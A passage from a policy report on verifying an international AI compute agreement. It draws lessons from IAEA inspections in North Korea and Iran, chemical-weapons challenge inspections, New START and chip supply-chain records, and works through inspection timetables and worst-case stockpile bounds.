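North Korea refused mainly on the grounds that the sites were military and that the agency was relying on information from a third party. Blix answered that a military label doesn't exempt a site if the agency has reason to think it relevant, and he offered to discuss arrangements that would protect military secrets. The second objection was more awkward, because an adversary of North Korea had supplied the pictures. But the agency could reply that its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration. An AI inspectorate would be in a similar position if a rival state gave it a photograph of an alleged data center. It would have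 a stronger case if it had first found a discrepancy in the suspected state's own figures.

North Korea's announced withdrawal had no immediate legal effect because a state has to give three months' notice, so its safeguards obligations continued until at least 12 June. But the notice changed the negotiation, since the other governments now had to persuade North Korea to stay in the treaty as well as to open the two sites.

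On 11 May the Security Council called on North Korea to comply but attached no penalty. Thirteen members voted in favour, none voted against, and China and Pakistan abstained, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *Resolution S/RES/825(1993)* (1993). On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, the United States persuaded North Korea to suspend it and to accept normal inspections at the seven sites it had declared. North Korea still kept the two waste sites closed. In September, in a letter that the United Nations circulated, its minister of atomic energy told Blix not to insist on "inspection only" and called the nuclear issue a political one.

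### Gains and failures

Before North Korea refused any request, the agency's inspectors had been working there for months and had taken the samples that showed its declaration was false. They could not have taken those samples in a state that shut them out from the start.

With the referral, the Board also confirmed that the agency may demand a special inspection at a place the state never declared. Fischer notes that the agency's use of satellite pictures set a precedent for working with national intelligence. Once the agency had decided to use its formal powers, it moved fairly quickly, and the referral came 51 days after the request of 9 February. The Board later referred Iran by the same route.

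But the agency never found out how much plutonium North Korea had separated by 1992. In May 1994 North Korea hastily unloaded the fuel from its 5-megawatt reactor, in a way that made the reactor's history almost impossible to reconstruct. The Board suspended technical assistance in June, and North Korea responded by leaving the IAEA. That October it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two modern reactors. The deal put off full inspection until a large part of the reactor project was complete, which people at the time expected to take at least five to seven years. The deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea withdrew from the treaty in 2003, and inspectors had still not examined the two sites when it tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

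Whether the procedure failed depends partly on what one expected of it. Fischer thought the concessions were worthwhile if they had really persuaded North Korea to give up its weapons programme, and they did at least stop it from making plutonium at its known plants for eight years. Without the finding of April 1993, the United States would have had a weaker case for pressing North Korea. But the procedure could not force North Korea to admit inspectors, and the Security Council did not do so either.

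The agency has since been reluctant to use this power. It did not demand a special inspection in Syria even when the government refused to let inspectors return to the site of a suspected reactor that Israel had bombed in 2007. Fischer described the procedure as very confrontational, and officials who expect another refusal may well prefer to keep asking questions.

The delays would matter more for AI. Nearly eleven months passed between North Korea's declaration and its referral. The formal phase, from the February request to the Security Council's vote, took 91 days. In 91 days, 10,000 H100 chips could finish a training run of about 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

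### The challenge inspection and the test-ban treaty

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, a member state can ask another to explain something suspicious and should get an answer within ten days. It can also demand a challenge inspection, at short notice, of any place in the other state. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a similar on-site inspection to determine whether a suspicious tremor was a nuclear explosion. That treaty is not in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so or, in Russia's case, have revoked their ratification.

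| | Chemical challenge inspection | Test-ban on-site inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member council vote against it within 12 hours | Needs 30 votes in favour on a 51-member council, within 96 hours |
| Arrival in the country | As little as 12 hours after the state receives notice | Within six days of the request |
| Area | The perimeter around one suspected site | Up to 1,000 square kilometres |
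| Duration | 84 hours, unless both sides agree on more | 60 days, with a possible 70 more |
| Use so far | None | None, except in exercises |

The chemical weapons and test-ban treaties put the burden of winning votes on opposite sides. Under the chemical treaty, the suspected state needs 31 votes to stop a challenge inspection, so 11 members can ensure it goes ahead by abstaining. Under the test-ban treaty, the accuser needs 30 votes to start an inspection, so 22 members can prevent it by abstaining. A country with many friends or trading partners would find it much harder to block an inspection under the chemical rule. The accuser and the accused take no part in the chemical vote.

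The chemical inspection comes with 12 hours' notice, but up to five days may pass between the notice and the inspectors' entry to the suspected site. The accuser names a perimeter around the site, and the state may propose a different one within 24 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country. It must bring them to its proposed perimeter within 36 hours of their arrival. The two sides can keep negotiating there, but the state must give some access inside the accuser's perimeter within 108 hours of the team's arrival. In the meantime, the state must record the vehicles that leave, and inspectors may check them. Staff may also cover equipment and log off computers to protect secrets unconnected with chemical weapons.

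A five-day wait may be acceptable when the evidence is a chemical that soaks into concrete. A nuclear explosion leaves aftershocks and radioactive gas that inspectors can look for over several weeks, so inspections under the test-ban treaty can start even later. Evidence in a data center can disappear faster, because an operator can stop a training run in seconds, copy the weights over a cable and erase the logs. But it would be difficult to remove thousands of chips in five days without being noticed. An inspection after five days could therefore still find undeclared chips, but it would be poor at showing what they had been used for.

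No state has demanded a challenge inspection, even though the United States has for years accused several members of violating the convention. A government that demands one may have to reveal its intelligence, and it risks facing a demand in return. Worse, inspectors might find nothing, and the suspect could then claim that they had cleared it. To investigate Assad's Syria, members relied instead on missions that Syria had accepted and on investigators who worked largely from outside the country.

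Neither treaty gives inspectors a way to enter if a state flatly refuses. A state that turns back a chemical inspection team breaks the convention, and other members can then suspend its rights, recommend collective measures or go to the Security Council. North Korea's case also ended up at the Security Council, but the chemical procedure would get there in days rather than months, and nobody could mistake the refusal for a slow reply.

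### A draft agreement for AI

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) models its inspection rules on those for chemical weapons. The draft agreement aims to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks until it is safe to do so. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, and its members would have to keep any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility.

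A state with a concern about another would notify it directly. The other state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain. Scher and colleagues chose five days, half the deadline for chemical weapons, because digital developments spread quickly, and they think even this might be too long. Ten thousand H100s at 40 percent of full speed perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so a state using them could finish a prohibited run of 10²⁴ operations in a little under three days, before its explanation was due.

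If the explanation doesn't satisfy the other state, it can ask for a challenge inspection, for which the draft sets these terms:

- The request must rest on credible information about dangerous AI activities.
- The Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, must approve it by consensus.
- The state must then grant access within 24 hours. Until it does, officials from another member may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave.
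- Both the inspected state and the accuser must approve the inspectors.
- No state has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

The consensus rule is the main weakness. If the suspected site is in China or the United States, that government can block the inspection with its own vote on the council. The rule would work reasonably well against smaller members that have no seat. For the two states with most of the world's frontier AI development, the draft is weaker than the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which the accused state can't vote. Article X of another version of the text, published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence, requires only a majority of the council. That would help only once the council had grown, because a majority of a two-member council is both members.

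Scher and colleagues partly make up for this elsewhere in the same article. The United States and China would each run their own verification effort through their intelligence services, and the agreement's technical body would have to give both of them everything it received. Members would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other national technical means, and not to deliberately conceal anything from them. They would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A government that had just refused an inspection might ignore the promise about concealment, but the asylum offer depends only on the states making it, provided the whistleblower can leave the country.

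If the council approves an inspection and the state refuses entry, officials from other countries would have to be at the site within hours to watch it. A government that won't admit inspectors would probably keep these officials away too. The state could also delay an inspection without refusing it, by rejecting one proposed inspector after another. The draft sets no automatic consequence for missing the 36-hour, five-day or 24-hour deadline. The council may decide that there has been a violation, and may then call for sanctions or demand that the state give up hardware.

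The draft allows much more after that than older treaties do. Any member with credible evidence that another state is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement could take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by cyberattack and military strikes on AI hardware. These are a last resort, and the council reviews them afterwards. The threat gives a refusing state a strong reason to reconsider, but all the steps between an unanswered letter and an airstrike are discretionary. Governments would meanwhile be arguing about whether the refusal amounted to credible evidence, which the draft doesn't settle.

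### Inspections without an accuser

States are reluctant to accuse one another, which suggests a different design, in which an instrument reading triggers the inspection instead of an accusation. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, proposes this based on 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, drawn from an Uppsala University database of arms-control agreements. The paper came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, so its figures are preliminary.

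Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that in agreements between two states, the parties inspect each other 95 percent of the time and use inspectors from an institution 4.9 percent of the time. Agreements among many states use institutional inspectors 47.4 percent of the time. Institutional inspectors rely on remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals that report continuously, eight to nine times as often as inspectors from the parties do. The researchers conclude that an AI treaty with many members should have its own inspectorate, with continuous monitoring of computing power as its main tool and visits as a backup.

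These percentages show what negotiators chose, but not whether it worked. Some are also based on very few cases. If the percentages count mechanisms, 4.9 percent is at most four of the 99, and reclassifying one or two could substantially change the tenfold difference between two-party and larger treaties.

The database also contains ten clauses that forbid interference with national technical means and seven that forbid concealment from them, all in two-party treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore think that such protection would be new in a treaty with many members. But the lack of examples from larger treaties seems to result from how the database classifies agreements. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which had 22 original signatories, contains both kinds of clause, and the test-ban treaty also forbids interference. An AI agreement would have more precedent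 than the database shows.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a network that would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, and any readings operators volunteer. An unusual pattern would automatically give the inspectorate the right to a challenge inspection. They argue that challenge inspections go unused when the violator has a powerful protector, so verification shouldn't depend on a government being willing to accuse the violator. This describes Syria well, but it explains less about suspected states that had no such protector, where the fear of finding nothing was probably more important. Automatic triggers would help with that too, because no government would be embarrassed by a false alarm.

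There would be false alarms. Suppose the network watches 200 data centers, and each has a 1 percent chance in any month of producing an innocent pattern that looks suspicious. The inspectorate could then expect

200 × 0.01 × 12 = 24

false alarms a year. If all the sites were in one country, that would exceed the 20 inspections a year that Scher and colleagues allow, before anyone had cheated. Inspectors would have to resolve most alarms with a written question first, or set the threshold higher and miss more real violations. Governments would presumably argue over the threshold during the negotiations, and might demand one so high that it never bothered them.

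A trigger can start an inspection without an accuser, but the state can still refuse to admit the inspectors. It can also cut off many of the readings that the trigger needs, because grid data and operators' readings come from the state itself or from companies it controls. Foreign exporters' records would still be available. The treaty could partly address this by counting a lost signal as an anomaly. Switching off the monitoring would then start the inspection timetable, and the inspectorate wouldn't have to wait for evidence it could no longer collect.

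### A specimen timetable

The timetable below is an illustration and is not from any existing or proposed treaty. It combines the short deadlines of Scher and colleagues with the voting rule of the Chemical Weapons Convention and the automatic start that Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend. Suppose a state has declared 100,000 H100-equivalents, but an exporter's records show that it also received 12,000 H100 chips it did not list. The inspectorate's routine comparison of the two figures triggers the query, so no government has to make an accusation.

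| Day and notice | What the notice must contain | The state's deadline | What follows automatically if it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0: query | The declared figure, the conflicting record with its date and margin of error, one precise question, and a list of documents that would settle it | Acknowledge within 36 hours and answer by day 5 | All members learn that the query is open, and the inspectorate sends a second notice |
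| Day 5: second notice | The query again, the gaps in any partial answer, and other acceptable ways to reply, such as serial numbers | Day 10 | The inspectorate publishes the 12,000 chips as unconfirmed and requests a visit |
| Day 10: visit request | The places to visit, the purpose, the equipment, the inspectors' names, and what staff may cover up | Admit the team by day 13 | The request becomes an inspection demand, unless three quarters of the members entitled to vote oppose it within 12 hours |
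| Day 14: inspection demand | The exact perimeter, the time of arrival, and the obligation that a refusal would breach | Access within 24 hours | The inspectorate records a refusal, and members suspend new chip exports to the state |
| Day 15: notice of inability to verify | What inspectors have and haven't confirmed, the date of the last baseline, and how the state can still comply | Day 22 | The inspectorate reports to all members and the Security Council without a vote |

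Every notice would also describe the consequences of missing the next deadline. Inspectors would come from a list that the state had approved when it joined, so it couldn't cause delays by objecting to them one by one. The state could ask once for five more days, with a reason. It could halt the process at any point by producing the records or opening the site, which would also end the export suspension. A ministry that had only lost an invoice would face few consequences before day 14.

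The automatic consequences are deliberately limited to steps that the inspectorate or other members can take without the suspected state's help, since a penalty that the state must carry out itself is useless if it refuses. Some governments would dislike giving up their discretion over exports, particularly if their own companies lost sales, and might insist on a vote at that stage. A vote would give the suspected state a chance to lobby, and probably another few weeks.

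Automatic steps could also provoke a withdrawal that slower diplomacy might avoid. North Korea announced its withdrawal 15 days after the Board declared access urgent, and a state facing this timetable might do the same on day 14. The agreement could require several months' notice of withdrawal and keep the timetable running during that period, as the safeguards agreement did in 1993. If the state ignored those obligations, the other members would still have a legal basis for the final report.

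Even this schedule is slow by AI standards. If the 12,000 chips exist and run at 40 percent of full speed, they can perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations by day 22, nine times the limit Scher and colleagues propose. Halving every deadline would still let the chips perform more than four times the limit, and would leave an honest ministry two and a half days to find the invoices.

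## How fast a verified account goes out of date

An inspectorate's last confirmed count gets older while it waits for an answer. This may matter after a week or only after a year, depending on what the inspectors counted and how they tracked it between visits. Inspectors use "continuity of knowledge" to mean an unbroken record that a confirmed holding has not changed or moved. The IAEA lost it in Iran, first for enrichment machines and later for uranium. From 2020 onwards, the United States and Russia lost much of it for each other's long-range missiles.

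### Seals and cameras

Measuring uranium takes time because an inspector has to weigh each cylinder and measure how enriched its contents are. To avoid repeating this at every visit, the inspector closes the cylinder with a seal that nobody can open without leaving marks. A camera also photographs the store too often for anyone to move a cylinder between pictures. If neither the seal nor the pictures show signs of tampering at the next visit, the old measurement still holds.

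If the camera stops for a week, the inspector has to measure again. The new measurement shows what is in the store now, but not what passed through it during the gap. That may be enough for a fixed stock, but not for something the state keeps producing, such as centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors who have filmed a workshop without a break know how many centrifuges left it, but after a gap they can count only the ones the state is willing to show them.

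### Iran's missing recordings

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The deal gave the IAEA more access than ordinary safeguards do, including to the workshops that make centrifuge parts. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. On 23 February 2021 Iran ended most of the extra access. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit places beyond the declared plants. It also stopped applying a rule that required it to report any new plant as soon as it decided to build one.

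The agency and Iran agreed on a stopgap meant to last three months. The cameras in the workshops would go on recording, but Iran would keep the recordings and hand them over only if the United States lifted its sanctions. In principle, the agency could watch the recordings later and fill in the missing period.

The arrangement depended on the cameras working and on Iran letting inspectors service them. In September 2021 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Board of Governors that the agency's confidence "had been declining over time and had recently significantly further declined", according to Crisis Group, a research organisation that follows conflicts. Iran had by then promised to let inspectors service the cameras, but it kept the inspectors out of a centrifuge workshop at Karaj, where it had removed the cameras after sabotage. Crisis Group also reports that in November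 Grossi told the Board that repeatedly extending the stopgap was itself becoming a problem. Each extension added months of recordings that the agency would later have to match against Iran's accounts, and made it more likely that some camera had failed unnoticed.

In June 2022 the IAEA's Board of Governors criticised Iran, and Iran took down 27 of the agency's cameras. The IAEA never received the earlier recordings, and it later concluded that it had lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's production and stock of centrifuges.

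At the time this looked like the smaller part of the problem. Inspectors still visited the enrichment plants almost daily, as Asharq Al-Awsat notes, and they knew how much uranium Iran had and where it was. They didn't know how many centrifuges Iran had in reserve, but Iran would need a plant to run them in, and the inspectors were visiting every plant they knew of.

### The 440.9 kilograms

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors arranged to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the agency immediately stopped its inspections. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June, and by the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety.

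No inspector has visited the Isfahan plant. The IAEA told its members in a confidential report of 13 November 2026 that it doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats think the plant is in a tunnel network that the bombing targeted.

The agency's last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium is also from that June. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent on 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms, and the agency estimated the other 8 kilograms, a little under 2 percent, from information Iran had supplied and the plants' past operating records. At 60 percent, 440.9 kilograms contain about 265 kilograms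 of uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs at 25 kilograms each after some further enrichment.

Iran had 440.9 kilograms on one day about a year and a half ago, though news reports often give that figure as the amount it has today. The agency now says it can't provide any information on the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of the stockpile.

Inspectors did return to some sites after the 2025 strikes. The table shows what they could visit in each period.

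| Period | Sites open to inspectors | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021–June 2022 | Declared nuclear facilities, including enrichment plants | Centrifuge workshops, where Iran kept the recordings |
| June 2022–12 June 2025 | Declared nuclear facilities, including enrichment plants | Centrifuge workshops, with no usable record |
| 13 June–late August 2025 | None | Everything |
| Late August 2025–27 February 2026 | 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities, at least once each | All the bombed facilities and the new Isfahan plant |
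| Since 28 February 2026 | The Bushehr nuclear power station | Everything else |

The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) lists ten inspections in October and November 2025 alone, three at Bushehr and seven in Tehran. But JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that agency staff have visited Iran only once since the strikes of June 2025.

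The inspectors' return was already in doubt before the second war. In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, including at the bombed sites. Iran declared the agreement over on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution on Iran. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the agency again stopped work. Inspectors have since returned only to Bushehr, which runs on Russian fuel and is probably the least worrying nuclear site in the country.

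The agency's reports from before and after this second break show how quickly its knowledge shrank. In February 2026 it could still confirm that, as of late December, nobody was extracting plutonium at two facilities in Tehran. By June it could no longer confirm this because it had no recent visit to rely on, even though the facilities had not moved or changed hands. In February the agency also said that it couldn't verify the size of the uranium stockpile "at the affected facilities", but in June it dropped those words because it could no longer verify the stockpile anywhere in Iran.

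International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors aim to detect the loss of one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month. By that standard, their check on Iran's stock was overdue in July 2025.

### Vehicles at a tunnel

The IAEA has continued to watch Iran with commercial satellite images. In early 2026 it saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent, and activity at the bombed enrichment plants. But it wrote that without access it could not "confirm the nature and purpose of the activities". The vehicles might have been there to repair a road, clear rubble or take the uranium away.

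Satellites were better at showing damage. In March 2026 the agency could see that bombs had hit the entrance buildings of an enrichment plant at Natanz and severely damaged a heavy-water plant. Grossi has also said there are no signs that Iran is trying to repair or rebuild its damaged facilities, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Such images are useful for sites people already know to photograph, but they offer much less reassurance about an enrichment plant whose location the agency doesn't know.

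### Iran's reasons

Iran says it can't let inspectors into places that other countries are bombing or threatening to bomb. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (Najafi, 2026), its ambassador told the IAEA Board in September that safe access was "materially impossible". He argued that international law lets a state suspend a treaty obligation if events make it impossible to perform, and pointed out that the agency had itself withdrawn its inspectors for safety reasons. He blamed the loss of continuity of knowledge on the war. In November a deputy foreign minister said inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war ended for good and Iran's other conditions were met.

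The agency replies that a state can't suspend its safeguards agreement or make it conditional on an end to threats. The United States, Britain, France and Germany say that no technical obstacle now keeps inspectors out and that the inspectors have long been ready to return (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Russia and China side with Iran.

Iran's argument is reasonable for the bombed tunnels, where a new strike could kill the inspectors. It is weaker for paperwork, because Iran could send the agency a written account of what happened to the uranium without anyone entering a tunnel. The agency also offered to examine the design of the Isfahan plant at an office in Tehran. But a written account would reveal where the uranium is, and Iran claims that the agency would pass secrets to the countries that attacked it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's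 Grossi*. A government that expects more air strikes has a good reason to keep the location secret, whether or not it is planning to build a bomb.

Diplomacy hasn't reopened the sites. The United States and Iran signed a framework deal in June 2026, and Grossi said inspections were "going to happen", but Tehran denied agreeing to any, according to Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026). Iran says American attacks resumed about three weeks after the signing. In September the Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China can veto sanctions.

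The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow military strikes on AI hardware, and Iran's case also suggests a drawback of such strikes. The strikes of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known working enrichment plants, but they also ended the inspections that had kept track of the uranium. Governments that bomb a data center might likewise lose track of the surviving chips.

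### New START, from inspections to estimates

The United States and Russia had no inspectorate between them and checked each other directly. Their New START treaty, in force from February 2011, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. Three arrangements kept the accounts up to date:

- Twice a year, each government gave the other a full list of its missiles, launchers and bombers, with their locations.
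- Between lists, it reported changes, such as a missile moving to another base, usually within five days.
- Each side could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base, for example, the visitors chose a missile and counted the warheads on it, under covers that hid their design.

By early 2023 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. The inspections were meant to test the lists, and were too few to count everything. Each missile had its own identifying number, and an officer who left a missile off the list or listed it at the wrong base could not know which base the Americans would inspect next.

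This system broke down over three years. The two sides stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The United States wanted to resume them in August 2022, but Russia refused, complaining that Western sanctions and visa rules would keep its inspectors from travelling. On 21 February 2023, President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia stopped sending lists and notifications, but promised to stay within the treaty's limits and to keep announcing missile test launches under an older agreement.

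Russia's last declaration listed 1,549 warheads on 540 deployed missiles and bombers as of 1 September 2022. The United States had last inspected a Russian base in March 2020, so its physically checked account was two and a half years older than the declared one. An AI inspectorate should record the dates of both the latest declaration and the last inspection, because a state can keep sending declarations on time long after inspections stop.

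The United States responded by withholding its own half-yearly list in March 2023. On 1 June it stopped sending notifications about its missiles and launchers, revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and stopped sharing data from missile tests. It offered to reverse all this if Russia returned to compliance. Russia didn't, but the countermeasures did end an arrangement in which only one side supplied information. They were fairly mild, since the United States had published its totals in May, with 1,419 warheads on 662 deployed missiles and bombers.

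After that, each side relied on satellites, other intelligence and whatever the other published. Russia had the easier task because the US government publishes detailed budgets and debates them in Congress. The State Department wrote in its yearly reports that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit and may have gone slightly over it at times in 2023 and 2024. It saw no sign of a large breach but would not certify that Russia had kept to the limit. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that estimates nuclear forces from public evidence, put Russia's deployed strategic warheads at about 1,700. This is higher than a count under the treaty's rules would be, partly because the group estimates the weapons available for bombers, while the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead.

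These estimates stayed fairly steady, but that doesn't prove them right, since no inspector could check them. They are plausible because missile forces change slowly. Building a submarine takes years, and a missile silo can't be moved. The number of warheads on each missile can change faster. Many missiles carry fewer than they could, and analysts at the Federation of American Scientists have estimated that each country could roughly double its deployed warheads by filling the spare places. From above, a closed silo looks the same with one warhead in it or three. Similarly, a satellite can show a data center but not the model its chips are training.

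New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally accepted, and on the day the treaty expired he called for a new and better one. Russia first said that neither side was still bound, then that it would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. Even if both have done so, neither sends the other lists or accepts inspections. Their promise not to interfere with each other's satellites has also lapsed.

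### How far a holding can grow

The effect of time on a count can be worked out with simple bookkeeping. What a state holds today is what it held on the date of the baseline, plus what it has acquired since, minus what it has lost. The most it could hold is therefore

U = B × (1 + e) + r × t

where B is the confirmed baseline, e its margin of error, r the greatest possible inflow per month, and t the number of months since the count. The formula assumes that the state has lost nothing, because the aim is to find the worst case.

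Suppose inspectors confirmed that a state had 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, to within 2 percent, and then the state stopped cooperating. Outsiders think it could be acquiring at most 25,000 a month without declaring them. After a year the upper bound is

1,000,000 × 1.02 + 25,000 × 12 = 1,320,000

| Months since the count | Upper bound (H100-equivalents) | Above the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,020,000 | 2% |
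| 1 | 1,045,000 | 4.5% |
| 6 | 1,170,000 | 17% |
| 12 | 1,320,000 | 32% |
| 24 | 1,620,000 | 62% |
| 36 | 1,920,000 | 92% |

The state might still have exactly 1,000,000. It might have fewer, since chips fail and their owners can sell them, so the lower bound falls over time as well. For an agreement that limits how many chips a state may have, the upper bound matters most. If the limit were 1,200,000, the other parties could be sure that the state was within it for

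(1,200,000 − 1,020,000) / 25,000 = 7.2 months

After that they would have to admit that they don't know.

In this example, a better estimate of smuggling and factory output would extend the assurance far more than a better count. By the same calculation, if inspectors had counted twice as accurately and cut the error to 1 percent, the assurance would have lasted 7.6 months, or about 12 days longer. If outsiders could show that the inflow was at most 12,500 a month, it would have lasted 14.4 months. Estimates of the inflow come mostly from trade and production records.

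Most of the likely errors in the bound's inputs would make it too low. The formula leaves out the chips at any hidden site the state already had when the inspectors made their count. The inflow may also grow. If it starts at 25,000 a month and grows 3 percent each month, the first year's total is about 355,000 instead of 300,000, and the bound rises to about 1,375,000. Analysts would also set the bound too low if they counted the inflow in chips rather than in H100-equivalents, since newer chips are faster.

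Applying the formula to Iran shows why the missing camera recordings of 2021 matter now. Between 17 May and 13 June 2025, the agency's figure for uranium enriched to 60 percent rose from 408.6 to 440.9 kilograms, or about 36 kilograms a month. The strikes then put the known plants out of action, so there is no good reason to think Iran kept up that pace, which would have given it over 1,000 kilograms by November 2026. The true inflow may well be zero. But the agency can't set a firm upper limit on it, because Iran has an enrichment plant that no inspector has seen and an unknown number of centrifuges that it could have installed there. With an unbroken record from the workshops, the agency could at least calculate how much those centrifuges could produce.

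### Where a holding can go

Knowledge of where something is goes out of date much faster. A lorry that covers 600 kilometres a day could, after t days, be anywhere within a circle of area

A = π × (600 × t)²

The possible search area grows to about 1.1 million square kilometres in one day and about 4.5 million in two. Iran has an area of about 1.6 million. Roads, mountains and borders make the real search area smaller, but within two days of losing sight of the Isfahan tunnels, outsiders would have had to consider most of the country, even though the quantity they were looking for had barely changed.

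The table compares four kinds of holding. The growth rates for missiles are rough, and the one for chips comes from the example above.

| Holding | When the known location becomes unreliable | How fast the quantity can grow |
|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | Within a day or two | 8 or 9 percent a month in Iran before the strikes, perhaps zero since |
| Missiles in silos | Only after years | A few percent a year |
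| Missiles on mobile launchers | Within hours | A few percent a year |
| AI chips | Within days, though they need weeks or more to work elsewhere | 2.5 percent of the baseline a month |

A verified count can go out of date quickly. While Iran's plants were running, its stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent could grow by a third in less than four months. A count of chips would stay useful for longer than a count of uranium, but not as long as a count of missiles, which take years to build in large numbers.

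Chips are harder to move in bulk than uranium. Iran kept its 60 percent enriched uranium in cylinders about the size of a diver's air tank, and a few lorries could have carried them all. A hundred thousand H100s usually sit in 12,500 servers of about 130 kilograms each, which together weigh some 1,600 tonnes and would fill around a hundred lorries. To run them, a state would need a building with roughly 140 megawatts of electricity, plus cooling and cabling. It could empty a data center within days of expelling the inspectors, but it couldn't use the chips until it had somewhere to power them.

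Losing track of where material is matters more when a state needs only a little of it to do harm. A tenth of Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium would be about enough for one bomb, so even a small part of the stock is worth hiding. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, 10,000 chips could complete a prohibited training run in under three days. A state would gain little by hiding that many if an agreement covered only training runs that need hundreds of thousands of chips. A lower limit on training therefore makes an agreement depend more on inspectors knowing where every chip is, and they would lose that knowledge first.

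Suppose the state lets inspectors back in after the year in the example, and they again find 1,000,000 H100-equivalents at the declared sites, to within 2 percent. They would then know where most of the old stock is. But the state could have up to 1,320,000 in all, and the declared sites might hold as few as 980,000, so as many as 340,000 could be elsewhere. To lower that figure, the inspectors would need to know how many chips the state bought or made while they were away, which they can't learn by recounting the same halls.

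## Counting chips from records held outside the country

Analysts can use foreign suppliers' records to estimate how many chips a state has received, even while inspectors are shut out. Subtracting the known chips from that total gives a rough count of those unaccounted for.

### Who keeps a record

A chip factory, or fab, prints dozens of identical circuits, known as dies, on a disc of silicon called a wafer. A packaging plant mounts the working dies next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep them in use. Server makers build the finished chips into machines, often eight to a machine, and sell the machines directly or through distributors.

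Only a few companies handle the early steps of AI chip production. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of the best high-bandwidth memory. Many more companies work later in the supply chain, and each keeps its own records.

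| Step | Who outside the country has a record | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Making the dies | The fab, usually TSMC | Wafers processed, working dies, the customer who ordered them |
| Making the memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Stacks sold to each buyer, which limit how many chips the buyer can finish |
| Packaging | TSMC and specialist packaging firms | Finished chips and rejects |
| Sale | Chip designers such as Nvidia, server makers, distributors | Models, serial numbers, prices, buyers |
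| Payment | Banks | Sums, dates, and sometimes the real payer behind a shell company |
| Transport | Airlines, freight forwarders, insurers | Weight, route, recipient |
| Crossing borders | Customs and export-licensing offices | Declared goods, value, destination |
| Installation | Service engineers, foreign data-center operators | Sites, repairs, racks in use, power consumption |

Fabs and packaging plants can say how many chips exist, but the buyer's name in their books may be false. Chinese firms have used shell companies and intermediary design firms to get around the controls, and TSMC-made dies reached the Chinese company Huawei in this way, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from a Washington think tank. Government sources put the number at more than 2 million dies in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the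 U.S.-China AI Race*, as Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* relates. Huawei joins two of these dies to make one Ascend 910C, and about 75 percent of the chips survive packaging, so it could make about

2,000,000 / 2 × 0.75 = 750,000 chips

TSMC was wrong about its customer's identity, but it knew how many dies it had made. Once investigators had worked out who was behind the orders, they could use TSMC's production figures to set an upper limit on how many of these chips Huawei could have. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, gives a broader count of over three million advanced dies that TSMC made for Chinese AI efforts, only some of them in breach of US rules.

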